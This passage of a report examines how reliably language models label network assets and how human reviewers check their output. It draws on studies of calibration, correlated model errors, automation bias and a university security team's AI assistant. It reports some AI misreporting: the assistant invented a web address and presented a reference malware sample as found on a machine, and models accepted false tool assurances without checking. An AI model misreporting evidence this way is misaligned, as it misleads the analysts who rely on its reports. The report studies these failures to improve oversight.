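where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A model that is 95% sure and wrong adds 0.90 to the total before averaging, and one that is 55% sure and wrong adds only 0.30. Someone who guesses at random and always says "25%" scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, at 0.367, was the recently released Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.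 A low Brier score partly reflects knowing more answers, so it is not a pure measure of calibration. Stronger models have also appeared since. But the spread is wide enough that a team should test its own model instead of assuming that a new one reports its confidence well.

Organizations often choose small local models for privacy, as Erlemann and colleagues did, and such models also let the operator inspect their internals. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli studied Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of its trivia answers but got 57.2% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first words and up to 0.837 for a simple classifier trained on its internal activity. The model's internals evidently contained information about its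 errors that its stated confidence did not convey. Further training raised the AUROC of the stated confidence to 0.774 but lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, and Cacioli tried this version only after the planned one had failed. The classifier and the training also needed 2,000 questions with known answers, and few organizations have that many reference labels for their assets.

Even testing the signal requires known errors. Cacioli recommends running the test with the prompt, task and threshold that the deployed system will use, and calculates that it takes at least 35 errors to establish that a model is confident about nearly everything. Erlemann and colleagues' deployment sent only about 16 links to people, so its review queue could not have supplied 35 errors.

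### Asking the same model again

A model that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong. A majority vote over repeated answers removes some random mistakes, but it cannot remove a mistake that the model makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers from the same model to each question in a run. More consistent answers were more often right, but the relationship was weak. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

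GPT-4.1 is an old model, and some of the questions may have faulty answer keys. Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of newer models, where 36% of the highly consistent answers from Claude Opus 4.7 were wrong. The questions were very difficult, so these error rates should not be applied to routine asset labels. But consistent errors probably occur in those labels too. If a server's name misleads a model once, it will usually mislead the model on every repeat.

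### Asking a second model

Two validators help most when they make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both accept the same false claim:

shared acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose that each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are unrelated, both accept only 1%, and disagreement exposes nine out of ten of either model's errors. With a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, both accept

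0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0325

or about 3.3% of false claims. Disagreement then exposes only about two thirds of each model's errors. If the errors coincide completely, it exposes none.

The study covered 15 open models and five sets of claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Half the claims in those tests were false, so the share should be much lower in an inventory where most entries are right.

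A common precaution is to choose two models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of classifier to read models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different developers lowered the correlation of their errors but hardly changed the share of false claims that both accepted. That share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, largely because some models were more accurate than others. A team would usually gain more from a more accurate second validator than from one made by a different developer.

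More accurate models may also share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors were more correlated between accurate models, and that two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared errors in a multiple-choice test, where models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of them, at least one model was right.

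That last figure is more encouraging for routing than the vote is. If at least one model is right on nearly every question, then at least one nearly always disagrees when the majority is wrong, and sending every split decision to a person would catch most of the majority's errors. But 15 models would often disagree, and reviewers would spend much of their time on questions the majority had answered correctly.

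### Voting on a knowledge graph

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) describes FactCheck, the closest benchmark to a test on an asset graph. Models label 13,530 facts from three general knowledge graphs as true or false. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters voted on each fact, and a fifth model broke ties. The vote gave steadier results than the individual models but did not consistently beat the best of them. Shami and colleagues think this may be because the models' knowledge and gaps largely overlap.

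YAGO, in which 99% of the sampled facts are true, is the graph most like a well-kept inventory. The vote's F1 score for false facts, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.02 on this graph. When the models also read web documents, the published scores imply that the vote caught about two of roughly 14 false facts and rejected about 170 true ones. A program that accepted every fact would have been 99% accurate, which is another reason to be careful with a validity rate of 99.6%.

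The web documents also made the models disagree less often. On DBpedia, a graph in which 85% of the facts are true, the four models split two against two on 24% of facts when they relied on their own knowledge with a structured prompt, but on only 9% when they all read the same documents. The vote's score for false facts barely changed, from about 0.37 to 0.39. A rule that sent ties to reviewers would have sent fewer than half as many facts, even though the models were hardly any better at finding false ones. On another graph, FactBench, the documents reduced ties and also greatly improved accuracy. Less disagreement can therefore mean that the models have improved, or only that they were given the same documents.

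These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones would probably get more of the facts right, but not necessarily about a private network, where old and new models depend on the same scan.

### When the model trusts the scanner

Erlemann and colleagues compare the model's answer with the scanner's findings, but the model's prompt already includes some of those findings. The comparison is useful only if the model's answer differs from a finding when that finding is wrong.

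Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with software code. They gave 11 model configurations pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, along with notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes claimed that a missing safety check was present (false assurances), and others claimed that an existing check was missing (false alarms). Liu and Gao compared the models' verdicts after false notes with those after true notes about the same operations.

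False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that the models found by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. Models tended to look for a check, and find it, when told it was missing, but tended not to look when told it was present. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms and only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually detect a false assurance but often had not checked.

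In an inventory, "not reachable from the internet" and "no known vulnerabilities" are assurances. If the scanner wrongly reports either one, the model may accept it and give the server too low a weight. The model and scanner then agree, so the disagreement trigger does not fire. The problem could be worse than in the code study, where the models could check the notes against the code, because a model that receives only a scan summary has no way to check it.

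Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify did not reliably help. It raised accuracy by 18 points in a first test and by a statistically insignificant 7 points in a second. Verifying each claim in a separate request, and showing the model which claims had failed, raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new examples. A second model gained 6 points, which could be chance. For an asset, the equivalent would be to probe the network again before the model assigns a weight.

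### How review can increase the number of missed assets

In the invented inventory of 10,000 assets, the model raised 294 false alarms and missed 20 of the 200 critical assets. Suppose the organization routes by stakes and by confidence, so reviewers see all 474 assets labelled "critical" and the 200 assets labelled "ordinary" about which the model was least confident. If those 200 included 5 of the 20 missed assets, confidence would be a helpful signal, since 200 "ordinary" labels picked at random would contain 0.4 missed assets on average.

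The calculation needs two more numbers, and both are assumptions, not measurements: reviewers correct 80% of the wrong labels they see and spoil 4% of the right ones. The queue of 674 contains 299 wrong labels (294 false alarms and 5 missed assets) and 375 right ones (180 critical and 195 ordinary assets). The expected number of errors after review is

wrong labels that reviewers leave: 299 × 0.20 = 59.8

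right labels that they spoil: 375 × 0.04 = 15.0

missed assets that never reach them: 15

total: 89.8

Review has removed more than two thirds of the errors. The missed critical assets behave differently. Fifteen are outside the queue, reviewers overlook one of the five inside it, and they wrongly downgrade 4% of the 180 critical assets that the model had labelled correctly:

15 + 5 × 0.20 + 180 × 0.04 = 23.2

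| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 294 | 67 |
| Missed critical assets | 20 | 23 |
| All errors | 314 | 90 |
| Precision | 38% | 73% |
| Recall | 90% | 88% |

Accuracy rises from 96.9% to 99.1%, while the organization loses track of three more critical assets.

The general condition follows from the two ways in which reviewers change the number of missed assets. They find some of those in the queue, and they create new ones by downgrading critical assets that the model had labelled correctly. Review reduces the number of missed assets only if

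missed assets in the queue × fix rate > correctly labelled critical assets in the queue × spoil rate

In the example, the left side is 5 × 0.80 = 4 and the right side is 180 × 0.04 = 7.2. To break even with the same queue, reviewers could spoil at most 2.2% of the correct labels. If they spoiled 4%, the queue would have to contain nine of the 20 missed assets, instead of five, to break even. If the model's confidence were as uninformative as Gemma 3 12B's was on exam questions, the queue would contain almost none of the missed assets, and the total number of errors after review would be about 27.

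The problem comes from reviewing the 474 assets labelled "critical". None of them can be a missed critical asset, so reviewing them can remove false alarms but cannot raise recall, and may lower it. The same is true of any stakes trigger that relies on the model's own rating. If reviewers saw only the 200 low-confidence assets, the number of missed critical assets would fall from 20 to 16. But reviewers would also wrongly change about eight correct labels on ordinary assets, so total errors would rise from 314 to 318.

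Which queue is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Reviewing the 474 assets removes about 235 false alarms but creates about seven missed critical assets, or one for every 33 false alarms removed. An organization should review them if it would rather miss one more critical asset than have 33 more false alarms. Missing a login server would be worse than 33 false alarms, because an attacker who takes it over may reach all the systems it gives access to.

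## How reviewers judge an answer they have already been shown

In the worked example for the review queue, reviewers were assumed to correct 80% of the wrong labels they see and wrongly change 4% of the right ones. Both rates depend on how people judge an answer they have already seen. Experiments with doctors, military cadets and members of the public show how much worse real rates can be.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

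Research on automation bias began in aviation, where crews share tasks with systems that monitor the aircraft and give advice. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed studies from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. Most of the studies found that decision aids improve performance overall, but people often fail to recognize the new errors an aid can introduce. Goddard and colleagues distinguish commission errors (acting on wrong guidance) from omission errors (failing to act because the aid gave no alert).

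*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) connects automation bias with complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system closely, by explaining both in terms of attention. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A security analyst who clears a review queue between incidents works under much the same conditions.

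When the advice is wrong, the reviewer at least has a claim to test. If the model labels the login server a test machine, the reviewer can look up what depends on it. The reviewer may skip that check, or do it and still get the answer wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people had opened enough information to see that the aid was wrong and followed it anyway. Checking still helps on the whole, since people who consulted drug references more frequently made fewer commission errors.

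When the aid leaves something out, the reviewer has no claim to test. Checking the entries on the list would not reveal an asset that the chip-design system of Hasan and colleagues had omitted, so a reviewer would have to work out independently what belongs there.

An "ordinary" label falls between these cases. Because the label is a claim, a reviewer who wrongly confirms it commits a commission error. But it also looks like the absence of a warning, so a busy reviewer has little reason to investigate.

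*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the drafts caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions. Physicians know what such a message should contain. A reviewer who has never seen a particular network knows much less about what its inventory should contain, so the two rates may well differ more in inventory reviews.

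### A trial with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. A random half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

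Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the main score, which gives points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that support or oppose each one, the final choice and sensible next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
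| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference in diagnostic reasoning on the other three would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did was probably larger.

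The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the 14 points is automation bias in the strict sense. That term covers only physicians who would have reached the right diagnosis alone but were misled by the planted error. The 14 points also include physicians who would have been wrong alone and missed the benefit of correct advice.

A 20-hour course and the freedom to ignore the model did not protect people from its mistakes, and this is the result that carries over best to asset labels. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested another safeguard on 72 physicians with AI training.

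The size of the effect carries over much less well. The physicians had over 12 minutes per case and wrote out their own reasoning, while a reviewer in the loop of Erlemann and colleagues only confirms or rejects a classification, and always sees it before judging the asset. Each medical case also had a best answer that the markers could recognize, whereas an asset profile may lack the fact needed to choose the right label. These differences suggest that security reviewers might do worse. But deciding whether a server is critical may be much easier than diagnosing a patient, especially for someone who runs the server.

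### Choosing a category beside a suggested one

Grading mammograms is closer to labelling, because radiologists put each image into one of a few standard categories. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms beside a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

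Readers' experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. In those cases, very experienced readers chose the right category for 45.5% of the images, compared with 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 19.8% for inexperienced ones. When the suggestion was right, the three groups chose correctly for 82.3%, 81.3% and 79.7% of the images, respectively.

These rates can replace the assumed ones in the hypothetical inventory of 10,000 assets. The queue still holds 299 wrong labels and 375 right ones, and 15 missed critical assets remain outside it.

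| Reviewers | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels spoiled | Errors after review | Missed critical assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 314 | 20 |
| As first assumed | 80% | 4% | 90 | 23 |
| Like very experienced readers | 45.5% | 17.7% | 244 | 50 |
| Like inexperienced readers | 19.8% | 20.3% | 331 | 56 |

With the last set of rates, review would make the inventory less accurate. The mammogram figures are probably too pessimistic for a choice between "critical" and "ordinary", because a reader with several categories can reject a wrong suggestion and still pick another wrong category, and neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. But the table shows how much the benefit of review depends on two numbers that few security teams have measured.

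Reviewers either accept or change a label, but a numerical risk weight can also pull their own estimate part of the way towards it, an effect known as anchoring. A reviewer who would have given a server 0.9 might, after seeing 0.3, settle on 0.6 and record a correction that is still much too low. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* raises the same concern about software that estimates how much of an essay a machine wrote. A figure such as 87% looks precise, and teachers may form an impression from it before assessing the essay in detail.

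### Experience with AI and knowledge of the task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people rely on AI in a national security task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their own answer.

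People with the least background in AI (a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience) had a 20% chance of switching their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence. People who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little think they understand it, and those who know more are aware of its limits.

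The curve describes reliance in general, because it counts switches to right and wrong answers alike. Many respondents also had good reason to accept help, since the average practice score was 2.65 out of five, hardly better than guessing. Skill at the task mattered about as much as background in AI. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This suggests that an inventory reviewer's knowledge of the network may matter as much as training in AI.

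Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjusting for AI background, practice scores and other differences. Cadets also switched answers more often when the AI had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when testing was still under way (4.6%).

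Kahn and colleagues think West Point's AI training may explain the cadets' caution, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, took the survey three years after the comparison group, and differed from it in many other ways. In the combined sample, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. This does not contradict the earlier curve, because the analysis looked for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

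Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice from the AI in about 45% of trials, which would make undue distrust much more common than undue trust. This figure is doubtful. They say that in these trials the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they count 516 of them for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds with any AI advice (half of 2,360 rounds, times 44%, is 519). If the 516 include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, the rejection rate counts keeping a right answer as rejecting right advice.

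In both aircraft experiments, people had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A reviewer in a hybrid loop usually has no earlier judgement to defend, so the low rates of following wrong advice in these experiments probably understate the risk for such reviewers. The design also excluded omission errors, because people could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

### Why people miss rare targets

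People are more likely to overlook something when it is rare. In an experiment published in 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for a target in a simplified version of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people in later studies missed 40% or more of the targets at a prevalence of 10% or below.

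This prevalence effect extends beyond volunteers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the prevalence of targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1%.

Searchers miss rare targets partly because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how, when targets become rare, people find fewer of them but also report fewer that are not there. They decide faster that an image is clear and look at fewer of the objects in it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that the cause is sometimes motor habit, because someone who has pressed "absent" a hundred times in a row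 may press it again too soon.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, shows why a stricter standard can be reasonable. Suppose that each image gives the searcher an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0 for clear images and on d for images with a target, both with a standard deviation of 1. The searcher reports a target when the impression exceeds a threshold. If p is the prevalence, total costs are lowest at

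threshold = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false report / cost of a miss)]

With d = 3, and if a miss and a false report are equally bad, the best threshold at 50% prevalence is 1.5, and the searcher misses about 7% of the targets. At 1% prevalence, the best threshold for a searcher with the same eyesight and skill is about 3.03, and the searcher misses 51%. Keeping the threshold at 1.5 would be justified only if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false report. A miss might be that bad for a login server, but reviewers are unlikely to apply that ratio unless somebody tells them to.

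The prevalence effect also differs from the lapses seen in classic vigilance experiments, where people watch for brief signals and miss those that appear while their attention wanders. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An asset record does too, so reviewers are more likely to miss an error because they stopped looking too early than because it disappeared.

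### Whether better models make errors harder to catch

As models improve, a smaller share of their labels will be wrong, and the prevalence effect suggests that reviewers will catch a smaller share of those errors. Reviewers' trust in the model could also lead them to miss more of the errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognize, since a better model probably stops making the obvious mistakes first.

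Fewer errors can survive review even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 labels and miss errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found for targets. If half the labels are wrong, reviewers miss 7% of 5,000 errors and leave 350. If 1% are wrong, they miss 30% of 100 and leave 30. But a team may keep relying on a catch rate it measured with a worse model, and would then expect seven surviving errors in the second case instead of 30.

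Unnecessary changes also matter more when errors are rare. In the second case, reviewers correct 70 labels, but if they also spoiled 4% of the 9,900 correct ones, they would add 396 errors. Review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers spoil fewer than 0.7% of the correct labels. Their reluctance to change labels makes them miss rare errors, but it also prevents bad overrides.

Evidence from written work is suggestive but indirect. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites rates of 1.47% for invented statements and 3.45% for omissions in clinical summaries written by language models, so errors in some text are already as rare as the targets in search experiments. It also describes an appeal in which the lawyer who filed non-existent cases and the trial court that relied on them in its order had both missed the error. Court cases like this show that qualified people can miss such errors, but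 these cases come to light because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often people miss errors or whether rarity was the cause.

In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had help from the chatbot with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ significantly on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is evidence against wholesale copying of the model, which should have produced some difference. But the trial included no planted errors, and a doctor who followed one bad suggestion in a hundred would hardly have changed the overall pattern.

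The experiments with planted errors also do not show whether automation bias is worse when errors are rare, because their errors were common. Suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms and three of six diagnostic cases. People still followed many of the wrong suggestions, so automation bias can occur even when errors are common. To test the effect of rarity, researchers would have to vary the error rate while holding the difficulty of the errors constant.

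*Counting the Bandages* (2026) has a suitable design, but its reviewer was an AI model, so its results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer checked short financial briefs that contained either no error or one planted wrong figure. The experimenters could set the error rate and tell the reviewer the rate, and they measured the reviewer's effort by counting the lines it looked up in the companies' accounts. A security team could run the same test on its own staff with asset records.

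Such a test would need to reproduce the mix of labels in the queue, because a single error rate can hide large differences between labels. In the invented inventory, 44% of the labels in the queue are wrong, but the rate is 62% for "critical" labels and 2.5% for "ordinary" ones. A reviewer who works through this queue will learn that "critical" usually needs correcting and "ordinary" almost never does. Both lessons are accurate, but they make missed critical assets more likely, because the reviewer becomes quicker to downgrade a critical server that is labelled correctly and slower to question the label on one that is marked "ordinary".

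## What security analysts do with model output at work

Laboratory experiments on automation bias plant errors and count how many people follow them. At work the errors occur on their own, and people can ignore the model, edit its draft or argue with it. The most detailed record of such work comes from a security operations center, a team that watches an organization's networks for signs of intrusion. Its analysts judge alerts instead of assets, but in both tasks a model proposes how serious something is, and a person who knows the organization accepts or changes the proposal.

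### A university's security team

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork at a large university. Two doctoral students joined the security team as analysts, worked regular shifts, and built an AI assistant, the Companion, around the routine they had learned. When given an alert, the Companion looked up the suspicious address in threat databases, searched the logs for the machine that had contacted it, and traced that machine to an owner. It then drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. The Companion ran on local models, mostly one with 30 billion parameters. It could only read data, so it could not block traffic or close a ticket (the team's record of an alert).

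For the last four months, other analysts could choose to use the Companion. Managers gave access only to experienced staff, to reduce the risk of overlooked mistakes. Six analysts ran 108 tickets through it between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of these. The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

Analysts reused some or all of the text of the model's draft in 98 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict in 72 (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%). They usually either kept the draft almost unchanged or rewrote much of it. On a text-similarity score, 59 reports matched the draft at 95% or more and 28 at less than 75%. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it lists the same machines and addresses. Text similarity is a poor measure of agreement, since the median score was still 94% among reports where analysts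 had deleted the recommended action.

The 69% for recommendations is also inflated by the 38 alerts that the Companion called benign. A benign draft recommends no action, so analysts had nothing to delete. In the other 70 tickets, they kept the recommendation 36 times, or about half.

### Overrides in one direction

The published totals imply the following breakdown of verdicts:

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
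|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts changed 36 of the Companion's verdicts, making 34 less serious and changing the other two from uncertain to malicious. They changed no benign verdicts. In all seven outright conflicts, the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst changed it to benign.

Recommended actions show the same pattern. Analysts deleted 34 actions, 24 from uncertain drafts and 10 from malicious ones. In two of the malicious cases, somebody had already taken the action. Banstola and colleagues saw no analyst add an action, but this finding is slightly weakened by their coding scheme, which has a category for deleted actions and none for added ones. One analyst also told the Companion to "change the report to block trycloudflare", which may have put a new action into the draft before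 the researchers compared it with the final report.

An innocent explanation for the asymmetry is that most of the Companion's mistakes were probably false alarms, because most alerts that reach a security team are harmless and the Companion was cautious. But the table would look much the same if analysts never questioned a verdict that an alert was harmless. In the invented inventory, too, reviewers who only lowered ratings would find none of the missed critical assets and could wrongly downgrade others.

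### What the analysts knew

Of the 26 alerts that went from uncertain to benign, 15 were for a machine on the network contacting a Cloudflare tunnel. These tunnels let people reach a program on a private machine from the internet through a temporary address. Intruders have used them to control machines they have broken into, so the alert looks worrying by itself. At a university, though, students often set up tunnels on their own devices for ordinary reasons. The analysts knew this, but none of the Companion's tools could have provided that information.

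*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from interviews with security practitioners. One organization's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night.

Tunnels are common, so an alert about one probably has a harmless explanation, but an intruder who used a tunnel on this network would set off the same alert. Another analyst gave the Companion a much broader rule, that everything ending in the university's domain "is not malicious". The rule would save time, but it would also clear a university server that an intruder had taken over. Inventory reviewers may be tempted by similar rules, for example that a machine with "test" in its name never matters.

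Only one of the seven conflicts was a clear error by the Companion. A Windows machine had contacted a public website that shows visitors their IP address. Malware that steals passwords uses such sites too, and the alert linked to one example of that malware for reference. The Companion reported the example as though somebody had found it on the machine.

Banstola and colleagues regard the other six as judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched a known attack pattern. The Companion labelled the traffic malicious because it matched the pattern, while the analyst labelled it benign because it had been blocked and came from an address with a clean reputation. Both labels can be right, because an attempt can be malicious even if the firewall stops it. An inventory can have the same ambiguity if nobody has specified whether "critical" refers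 to an asset's importance or to the risk that remains with existing protections in place.

In 26 tickets, the analyst also deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty before closing the alert as benign. Anyone who later reads or reuses such a report sees a confident verdict and can't tell that the model's output expressed uncertainty.

### Errors that both may have missed

The study cannot show how often the Companion and the analyst were both wrong, because its only record of the right answer is the report the analyst filed after reading the draft. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy, and suggest hiring others to redo some of the tickets. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and may have picked those they expected it to handle well. Any shared misses are most likely among the 38 tickets that both called benign,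 which nobody rechecked.

Tests with known answers suggest that a model's "benign" label is worth checking. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack, and compared five ways of organizing its investigation. One was the Companion's method, in which the model alternates between reasoning and looking things up. Each of the five missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When the model's searches returned no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place.

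*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. A model closed about 90% of the false alarms but also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included part of an attack.

These rates should not be applied to the university, because its tickets were of many other kinds. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from an intruder probing a website for files and weaknesses. The Companion also often gave hedged answers, which may have kept it from dismissing some attacks. Still, the tests show that agreement on "benign" is weak evidence when one party has read the other's answer first.

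There is some evidence that the university's analysts checked the Companion's output. In 51 tickets, the final report contained at least one image that the Companion had not captured, so somebody had probably looked at a source directly. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address in a draft had come from, and the Companion had invented it, the only fabrication the researchers found in the 108 tickets. However, analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message in only 17 tickets.

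### After the screenshots

At first the analysts hardly used the Companion, giving it only three tickets in more than four weeks. Its early drafts described the results of each lookup in words, and analysts did not trust them even when they were correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand.

In late May the researchers changed the software to also capture an image of the web page behind each lookup. The model could not produce these images itself, so an analyst could see that the evidence was real. For the next 105 tickets, 90% of the final reports kept at least some of the images. The Companion's share of the team's tickets rose from about 1% in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four.

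The median similarity between draft and report also rose, from 50% to 96.7%, but the first figure comes from only three tickets and is nearly useless as a baseline. The growth in use is better evidence, though other things also changed. Analysts had time to get used to the tool, the researchers revised the report layout in July, and some analysts wrote their own instructions for the model. The median similarity was 98.2% with those personal instructions, compared with 69.8% with the original ones. Analysts who already liked the Companion may have been more willing to customize it, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

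Greater use of the Companion's output does not mean the output was more accurate. Banstola and colleagues note that the Companion's substantive work stayed the same after the change, so any mistakes in its reasoning were more likely to reach the final report. Screenshots protect well against invented evidence, but much less well against wrong conclusions drawn from real evidence. When the Companion mistook the reference example for malware on the Windows machine, it looked the malware up in a public database, and a screenshot of that page would have been genuine but irrelevant.

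### More findings to check

The three most frequent users reported that the Companion saved them time. The researchers put the saving at 30% to 50% per ticket, but they had to rely on the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. A model that saves one person time can also create work for the next person.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, measured this in penetration testing, where people break into a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They recruited 40 testers, matched them in 20 pairs by experience, and gave each person eight hours in an identical copy of a test network. One member of each pair could use an AI coding agent. Experts then checked every reported finding against the evidence. The averages per person imply these totals:

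| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings to check | 411 | 139 |
| Accepted | 306 | 112 |
| Rejected | 105 | 27 |
| Share rejected | 25.5% | 19.4% |

Testers with the model produced 173% more accepted findings than those without it. Experts had three times as many candidates to check, mainly because the aided testers submitted more good findings. Quality fell only slightly, with experts reading 1.34 candidates for each one they accepted, compared with 1.24 for the unaided group. Each check may also have taken longer, because the evidence for one finding was often scattered over several of the 2,250 files that the aided testers' sessions left behind. Yu and colleagues do not report how much time the experts spent.

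Some of the mistakes would be serious in an inventory. One report said that a tester had extracted passwords from one machine, but the evidence showed they came from another. The weakness was real but attached to the wrong asset, and a reviewer could find the error only by checking the underlying record. Another report described a suspected flaw in a password-reset function as an account takeover, although nobody had taken over an account.

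The aided group made 58 distinct findings that the unaided group did not, but missed 16 that the unaided group made, including 11 in the two most serious classes. One reason may be that the model led testers along similar paths. Of the 13 aided testers who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same application.

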